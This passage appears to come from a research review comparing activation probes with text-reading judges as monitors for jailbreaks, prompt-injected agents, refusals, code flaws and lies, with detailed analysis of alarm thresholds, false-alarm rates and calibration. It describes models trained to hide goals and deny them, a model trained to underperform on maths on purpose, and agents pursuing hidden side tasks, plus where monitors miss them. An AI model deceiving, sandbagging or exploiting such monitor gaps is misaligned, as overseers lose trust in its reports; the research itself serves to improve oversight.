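A threshold can also fail because harmless texts in real use score higher than those it was set on. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC* with four detectors that use a model's internals to recognise jailbreaks. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

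One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. It flagged between 12% and 27% of the real users' prompts, depending on the model. A linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8% of them. With the same threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2, but it flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts instead of 5%.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate closer to the target. At those thresholds, however, the detectors missed many attacks of some types, including some types with a high AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the false positive rate on realistic traffic and the true positive rate for each type of attack, with AUROC as a supplement.

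### Gao's test of alarm thresholds

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fixed thresholds before looking at the test data and then checked how the alarms performed. The study covers four tasks:

- recognising high-stakes texts, using data from McKenzie and colleagues
- predicting whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request
- predicting whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, using the AgentDojo benchmark
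- predicting whether a browser agent will fail at its task

Gao compared monitors that used the visible text, the activations or both. For some tasks, the text monitor included forecasts from a 14B language model. Gao set each threshold on separate calibration data to keep false alarms to at most 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence. The table shows the results for the first three tasks.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Detected, 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
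|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| High stakes, both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal, text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| Refusal, both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Hidden instructions, text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Hidden instructions, last-token activation | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
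| Hidden instructions, mean activation | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

The monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 detected only 64% and 72% of positives at the 5% false alarm budget. Both missed the 80% target that Gao had chosen in advance, which is not a general standard. They might have detected more with looser thresholds, since their actual false alarm rates were only 0.7% and 2.4%. The high-stakes texts also appear to be the medical reports, the only dataset on which McKenzie and colleagues' probes did well at a 1% false alarm rate.

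AUROC was a poor guide to how much the activations helped. On high-stakes texts, adding them raised AUROC by only 0.018 but detection at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points. For refusals, AUROC rose twice as much, by 0.036, but detection rose by only 11 points.

In an exploratory experiment, Gao trained a refusal monitor to maximise the area under only the part of the ROC curve with a false positive rate (FPR) below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% FPR budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

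The hidden-instructions task gave the most extreme result. The agent attempted each case ten times. The monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions in at least one attempt.

The AUROC compares attempts, whereas the detection rate counts cases. The monitor also raised no false alarms on the test cases, so its threshold was stricter than it needed to be. It detected none of the 38 positive cases (Gao had planned for 40), but with so few cases, that result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9%. Still, anyone who saw only the AUROC would have expected a far better monitor.

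### How false alarms add up

A monitor may check one task many times, for example at every attempt or every turn of a conversation. If each check of a harmless task has a probability *p* of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability that none of *n* checks raises an alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each check has a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive in ten independent checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 20 checks, it is 64%. To keep the rate for the whole task at 5% with ten checks, each check would need an FPR of about 0.5%.

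Checks of the same task usually aren't independent, since a harmless task that looks suspicious once will often look suspicious again. With ten checks per task and a 5% FPR per check, the share of harmless tasks flagged could be anywhere from 5%, if all ten checks always agree, to 50%, if no two false alarms ever happen on the same task. Gao points out that researchers can't tell where a monitor falls in this range from the FPR for single checks, so they have to measure false alarms per task.

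On hidden instructions, the text monitor detected 36% of positive cases at the 5% budget with one attempt per case, and 5% with ten. One likely reason for the difference is that the highest score among ten harmless attempts is usually higher than the score of one, so the threshold has to rise to stay within the budget. The comparison is rough because the number of positive cases also changed, from 14 to 38.

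### Why a 5% threshold needs at least 59 negatives

A threshold that flags 5% of a small calibration set could easily flag 10% of new texts. To be confident of avoiding this, a developer can flag only texts that score higher than all *m* negative examples.

Consider the score that exactly 5% of all negatives exceed. The developer's threshold is too low only if all *m* calibration scores fall below that point. Each one does so with a probability of 0.95, so if they are independent, the probability that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%:

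$$0.95^m \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

The developer therefore needs at least 59 negatives. With 58, the threshold would still have a 5.1% chance of being too low. The developer would need 29 negatives for a 10% budget, 299 for a 1% budget and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget. AxBench's balanced test has only about 40 negatives per concept, too few to certify a 5% threshold for any single concept.

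With the minimum number of negatives, the threshold has to be the highest negative score, which may be so high that the detector misses most positives. More negatives allow a lower threshold. Gao could use the second-highest of 100 negative scores for hidden instructions and the twelfth-highest of 372 for refusals. The browser agent had only 23 independent negatives, too few to set a threshold for even the 10% false alarm budget. Its monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but its false alarm rate was zero only because, without a threshold, it raised no alarms.

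The examples have to be independent. Ten attempts at the same task count as one example, and so do 59 sentences from the same conversation. The examples also have to come from the same distribution as the texts the detector will be used on. On hidden instructions, Gao had 100 negative cases and could certify thresholds for the 10% budget, but the text and last-token monitors raised false alarms on 20.0% and 18.7% of the test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate as high as 18.7% would have been less than 0.2%.

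### Choosing a metric

| Use | Most suitable metric |
|---|---|
| Comparing layers or methods in research | AUROC, with TPR at one or two low false positive rates |
| Blocking messages automatically | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less, for each type of misuse |
| First stage of a cascade | TPR at the share of traffic the second stage can process |
| Sending cases to human reviewers | Precision at the expected share of positives, and TPR at the number of cases they can read |
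| Monitoring agents or long conversations | Detection and false alarm rates per task or conversation |
| Estimating how common a concept is, or weighing costs for each text | Calibration on recent traffic |

For every use except the research comparison, developers should set the threshold on one sample of realistic texts and measure the error rates on another. They should also report how many independent negative examples they used.

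F1 is suitable if false alarms and missed positives are about equally bad and the test has the same share of positives as real use. Few safety monitors meet both conditions. If researchers know how bad each kind of error is, a weighted error like the one in the Gemini study is a better choice, as long as they also publish the two error rates separately so that others can apply their own weights.

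## What can activations show that the model's answer does not?

Activations can show that a model has picked up a distinction even when its answer is wrong or missing. However, the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" often show nearly as much, so a wrong answer doesn't prove a probe is necessary. Text alone is least reliable for detecting lies, because two models can write the same denial when it is true of only one of them.

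### Unable, unwilling or untruthful

A model may be unable to put a distinction into words, it may refuse to answer, or it may give an answer that contradicts information in its activations. In all three cases, a probe could reveal more than the model's answer does, but showing this requires different evidence in each case.

| Why the answer falls short | Evidence that activations help |
|---|---|
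| The model can't state the distinction | The probe beats the model's best answer, after worked examples, reasoning and a fitted threshold. It also beats a text-only classifier trained on the same labels |
| The model refuses | On the refused texts, the probe ranks better than the model's probabilities for the possible answers |
| The model answers falsely | Independent evidence shows that the model believes something else, and the probe separates its lies from honest statements with the same wording |

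Refusals are easy to confuse with answers in the wrong format. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 models whether conclusions followed from premises. Of the 8B model's 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither "yes" nor "no". Its accuracy was 84.8% when those replies were counted as errors and 93.7% when they were excluded. Classifying all 1,200 cases with a single threshold on the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits gave 94.2% accuracy, so recovering the missing verdicts did not require a probe.

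That solution requires access to the judge's probabilities. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) left judges such as Claude Opus 5.5 out of its main comparison because the company interfaces blocked too many requests. A blocked request produces no score, whereas a probe scores every text.

### A misplaced threshold can look like hidden knowledge

The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, with 0.6B parameters, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions. Half of the conclusions were invalid because of a single change, such as an added negation, so the model's accuracy was 50%. Yet a logistic regression on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964 on kinds of argument that were missing from the regression's training data.

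The model always answered "yes", because its "yes" logit was higher than its "no" logit for every conclusion. But the difference between the two was usually smaller for invalid conclusions than for valid ones, and it separated them with an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. Moving the threshold on this difference raised accuracy to 81.0%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%. Letting the model reason at length raised it to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. For the 8B model, the logit difference had an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989.

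Villuri and colleagues suggest comparing the logits with a probe to diagnose why a model's answers are no better than chance. If the logits rank the cases well, the threshold is in the wrong place. If only the probe ranks them well, the model has computed a verdict that its output doesn't reflect. If neither does, there may be nothing to recover. On a task that involved following directions through a maze, the 0.6B model's logits scored 0.54 and its probe 0.58 for long paths, compared with 0.59 and 0.70 for short ones. The short paths are better evidence of a verdict missing from the output, because the correct verdict couldn't be predicted from the candidate answers alone.

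*Inside-Out* (2025) reports a larger gap on factual questions, averaging 40% in relative terms across three models. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge when an internal scorer ranks answers more accurately than any external one. Its internal scorer is a trained classifier, so some of the gap may come from the labels used to train it.

### Code reviewers that give the same answer twice

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) studies a practical case in which a company can't read the activations of a closed coding agent. The company can instead have an open model review the agent's code, then read that model's activations.

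Wiryadi trained a linear probe on each of five open models, using Python functions from before and after a security fix. The training data covered four types of flaw, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input. The first test used 152 functions from other software projects, covering the same types of flaw.

The second test used 234 real vulnerabilities of types missing from the training data. In 147 of them, the fix changed a single function, so the vulnerable and fixed versions form a pair that can be compared directly. A detector gets a pair right if it scores the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one, so random guessing would get 50% right and the threshold doesn't matter. The last four columns of the table show results on these pairs, with the model's own answer read from its logits.

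| Reviewer | Accuracy, probe | Accuracy, yes/no answer | Pairs right, probe | Own answer, no examples | Own answer, worked examples | Own answer, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.763 | 0.524 | 61.2% | 43.8% | 44.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.737 | 0.518 | 66.2% | 49.0% | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.770 | 0.488 | 60.8% | 33.6% | 35.4% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 0.737 | 0.500 | 66.9% | 48.6% | 45.6% | 53.1% |
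| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.717 | 0.500 | 63.4% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 56.2% |

The probes' lead of 22 to 28 points in the first test probably overstates how much information is missing from the models' outputs. A model that gives the same answer for both versions of each function is right about exactly one of them, so its accuracy is 50% even if its logits rank every pair correctly. In the second test, the models gave the same written verdict for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs.

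The second test avoids this problem by comparing scores, and the probes' advantage is smaller there. Their lead was statistically significant over prompting without examples on three models, over prompting with worked examples on four, and over reasoning on only one, DeepSeek-Coder. They got about a third of the pairs wrong. On 169 vulnerabilities of the types they had trained on, they got 64.5% to 79.8% right.

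DeepSeek-Coder's 33.6% is too far below 50% to be chance. Reversing its scores would give about 66%, which is better than its probe. Its logits therefore contain information about which version is vulnerable, but you need labelled pairs to discover that the scores need reversing. DeepSeek-Coder also gave no verdict on 16% of functions when prompted without examples, and on 2% when prompted to reason.

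Better prompts narrowed the gap, but the best prompt for each model still scored 3 to 16 points below the probe. With 147 pairs, the smaller differences could be chance. Wiryadi didn't test an outside judge. A stronger model might well find more flaws than the probes did, because the reviewers have at most 33 billion parameters and a flaw in a function is usually visible in its code.

The study also includes no text-only classifier trained on the same pairs. Security fixes often add recognisable code, such as a call that cleans the user's input, and such a classifier might learn to spot that code without a language model.

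### A deception probe against a judge that reads the transcript

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lie detectors on 31 open models. They kept trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. The test had about 5,000 answers and 128 system prompts.

The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the whole conversation, including any written reasoning, but not the system prompt. It rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model was lying, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a lie. The Apollo probe, named after the organisation that developed the method, was trained on the model's activations on prewritten statements about simple facts. Each statement followed a system prompt that encouraged either honesty or deception. At its threshold, the probe flagged 1% of answers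 to ordinary requests.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers that each detector classified correctly.

| Model | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.6 reason in writing before they answer, which often reveals the lie. Llama 3.3 doesn't, so the judge gets only a wrong answer, which could be an honest mistake. The strict threshold also hurt the judge, because a rating of 7 counted the same as no suspicion. Cooney and colleagues used similar lies to choose the probe's layer and other settings, but they didn't tune the judge's threshold.

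The order reversed on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The judge's median was 0.82, the Apollo probe's was 0.52, and a probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" reached 0.65. But the researchers had kept only the lies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning.

The code that set the threshold for an earlier Apollo probe result contained an error. Correcting it lowered the share of lies detected from 96% to 73.2%.

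### How can anyone tell what the model believed?

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways to mistake a false statement for a lie. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model believes, which would make its false statement honest.

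Researchers usually check whether a model knows the answer by asking the same question without any pressure to lie. For their honesty test, Tyagi and Heimersheim used only questions that the model had answered correctly under neutral prompts. For spam, they required only that the correct answer, "yes" or "no", have a higher logit than the other, and they acknowledge that this includes cases where the model is almost undecided.

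The check also depends on a correct answer key, because a wrong key can mark a truthful answer as a lie. When Cooney and colleagues used a model to review one public dataset of lies, its labels differed from the key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether the beliefs of models trained to lie affected their behavior on other tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's sentence into French. Their two base models showed the trained belief on such tasks 60% and 78% of the time. But proving that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they can already detect in some way.

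Cooney and colleagues trained a model to do badly on mathematics questions in English, and it reasoned about doing so on 94% of new ones. When the model denied having this goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.63. They argue, with some further evidence, that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. This explanation may be correct, but researchers can't measure how often a probe misses lies if they can explain its misses by saying the model wasn't lying.

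### Gao's information ceiling

Let *O* be everything the model was given, *A* its activations and *Y* the label. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from its input, so *A* = *f*(*O*). Gao points out that

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

where the left side is the information that *A* provides about *Y* to someone who already has *O*. It is zero because *O* determines *A*. Any detector *h*(*A*) is also a detector of the input, *h*(*f*(*O*)), so a judge with unlimited computation could run the model itself and copy the probe. Gao calls this an information ceiling.

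Real judges are limited, and a model's computation can make information much easier for them to use. Suppose the input is two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the concept is present when they are equal. A linear detector on the two numbers does no better than chance, as with the crossed rules and scenarios in the compliance audit. If the model multiplies the numbers, a linear probe on the product detects the concept perfectly, although the product contains no information that wasn't in the input.

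Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to what an observer can compute:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average log loss that an observer of type $\mathcal V$ can achieve, first without *X* and then with it. If the two labels are equally common, a linear observer gets 0 bits from the original numbers and 1 bit from their product. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes a similar argument about observers who have learned from limited data.

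When a judge sees everything the model saw, a probe can still have the advantage of reusing computation the model has already done, and it may need fewer labels than a classifier that starts from the words. Gao notes that a higher test score doesn't establish either advantage. Showing that a probe needs less data requires a learning curve, and showing that it needs less computation requires a comparison at equal compute.

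*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that a monitor with access to activations can beat one that reads the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. That holds for an ideal reader, but the code reviewers saw the whole function and still usually gave both versions the same verdict.

### When the judge sees less than the model

Now suppose that the judge reads only part of the input, *R*, and the model also saw *U*, which could be a system prompt or private reasoning. Given *R*, the activations depend only on *U*, so

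$$I(Y; A \mid R) \le I(Y; U \mid R)$$

Even an unlimited judge can now learn something new from the activations, but no more than it would learn from *U* itself. In Cooney and colleagues' trivia test, *U* included the instruction to lie. Showing the judge the system prompt would probably have removed most of the probe's lead on Llama 3.3. A company that monitors its own model can usually show the judge that prompt, so Gao asks researchers to state what the comparison leaves out.

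Hollinsworth and colleagues tested software agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The text monitors were given the agents' actions but not their system prompts or reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks for agents, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model detected 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than the monitor across SHADE-Arena and a second set of tasks. The steps labelled harmless included some from before an agent began its side task, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised many false alarms.

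The judge may also lack information in the model's weights. For example, whether a model has a hidden goal depends on its training, which the transcript may not show.

### A test that text alone can't solve

Benchmarks like AxBench can't test whether activations reveal beliefs that a model doesn't report, because the concept is in the text. There is no reason to expect Gemma to misreport whether a passage mentions square roots, and anyone can check by reading the passage. When a language model labeled the texts by reading them, as GPT-4o did for high-stakes conversations, that model would by definition score perfectly as a text-only judge. Such tests can still show that a probe needs less compute or fewer labels.

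This problem also affects one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests of lying. Their probes detected false answers to politically sensitive questions with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers from the text alone, so the test shows an advantage for the probes only over judges that share the models' censorship.

A better test would use two models with different hidden goals and have each deny both goals in the same words:

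| | Denies goal A | Denies goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to pursue A | Lie | Honest |
| Model trained to pursue B | Honest | Lie |

A judge that sees only the text performs at chance, however capable it is, because each denial is a lie in one row and honest in the other. A detector that only identifies the model also performs at chance, as does one that adds a score for the model to a score for the goal.

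Hollinsworth and colleagues came close to this design with eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half honest and half containing false statements, most of which contradict something earlier in the same text. When two versions denied the same goal, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. When each version denied both its own goal and goals it didn't have, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight.

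However, the models' logits detected lies as well as the probe did. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The models' written denials were false, but most could be detected from the probability of an admission. Future tests should include this baseline.

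Comparing replies with the same wording can also show that a probe is weak. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, they found 78 lies and 112 honest denials that all read "I do not know the answer." They built difference-in-means directions from deceptive and honest roles. On identical replies like these, the directions separated lies from honest denials no better for Llama and Qwen than random directions might. The directions seem to have detected mainly the wording of a denial.

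A direction built from what the model knows did better. Al Zami and colleagues put the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, then took the difference between the mean activations. This direction separated lies from honest denials in the same words on two of the four models, barely did so on a third, and failed on the fourth. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so a judge could do better than chance by guessing which questions a model would know the answer to. Giving the same questions to a model that knows the answers and one that doesn't would remove that clue.

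Al Zami and colleagues also ran the transcripts of models trained to lie through the original model, before that training. If a detector picks out the lies equally well there, it is responding to the text. The test would also need many separately trained models, because even a thousand denials from one model are evidence about only one hidden goal.
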